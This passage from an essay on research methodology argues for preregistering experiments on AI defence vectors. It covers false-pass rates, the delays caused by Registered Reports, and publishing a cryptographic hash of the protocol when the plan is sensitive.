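This is a good reason not to treat the word "preregistered" as a mark of quality, but it doesn't justify skipping registration. Increasing the number of runs to 35 and resetting the threshold for a 5% error rate would let nearly every good vector pass and lower the share of passes that are false to about 31%. A stricter threshold would lower it further. Registration addresses the choices a team makes after seeing its scores, which are a separate source of error that extra runs don't reduce.

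The most practical objection to Registered Reports is delay. The experiment can't start until reviewers have assessed the plan, which may take a few months, and companies replace their models several times a year. A defence tested on last year's model may interest nobody. This seems a sufficient reason not to require Registered Reports for fast-moving work. They are better suited to expensive confirmations whose results people will rely on for years.

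An ordinary registration needs no reviewer, and the team has to settle most of its contents before starting the runs anyway. If the plan is sensitive, the team can publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone edits the document. Nguyen printed such a code for the protocol of the prompt comparison. The hash proves the plan's date only if someone outside the team receives it before the experiment. A registered confirmation doesn't have to delay an urgent defence. The team can deploy the vector based on its screening result, say that the effect is provisional, and run the final test in the meantime.
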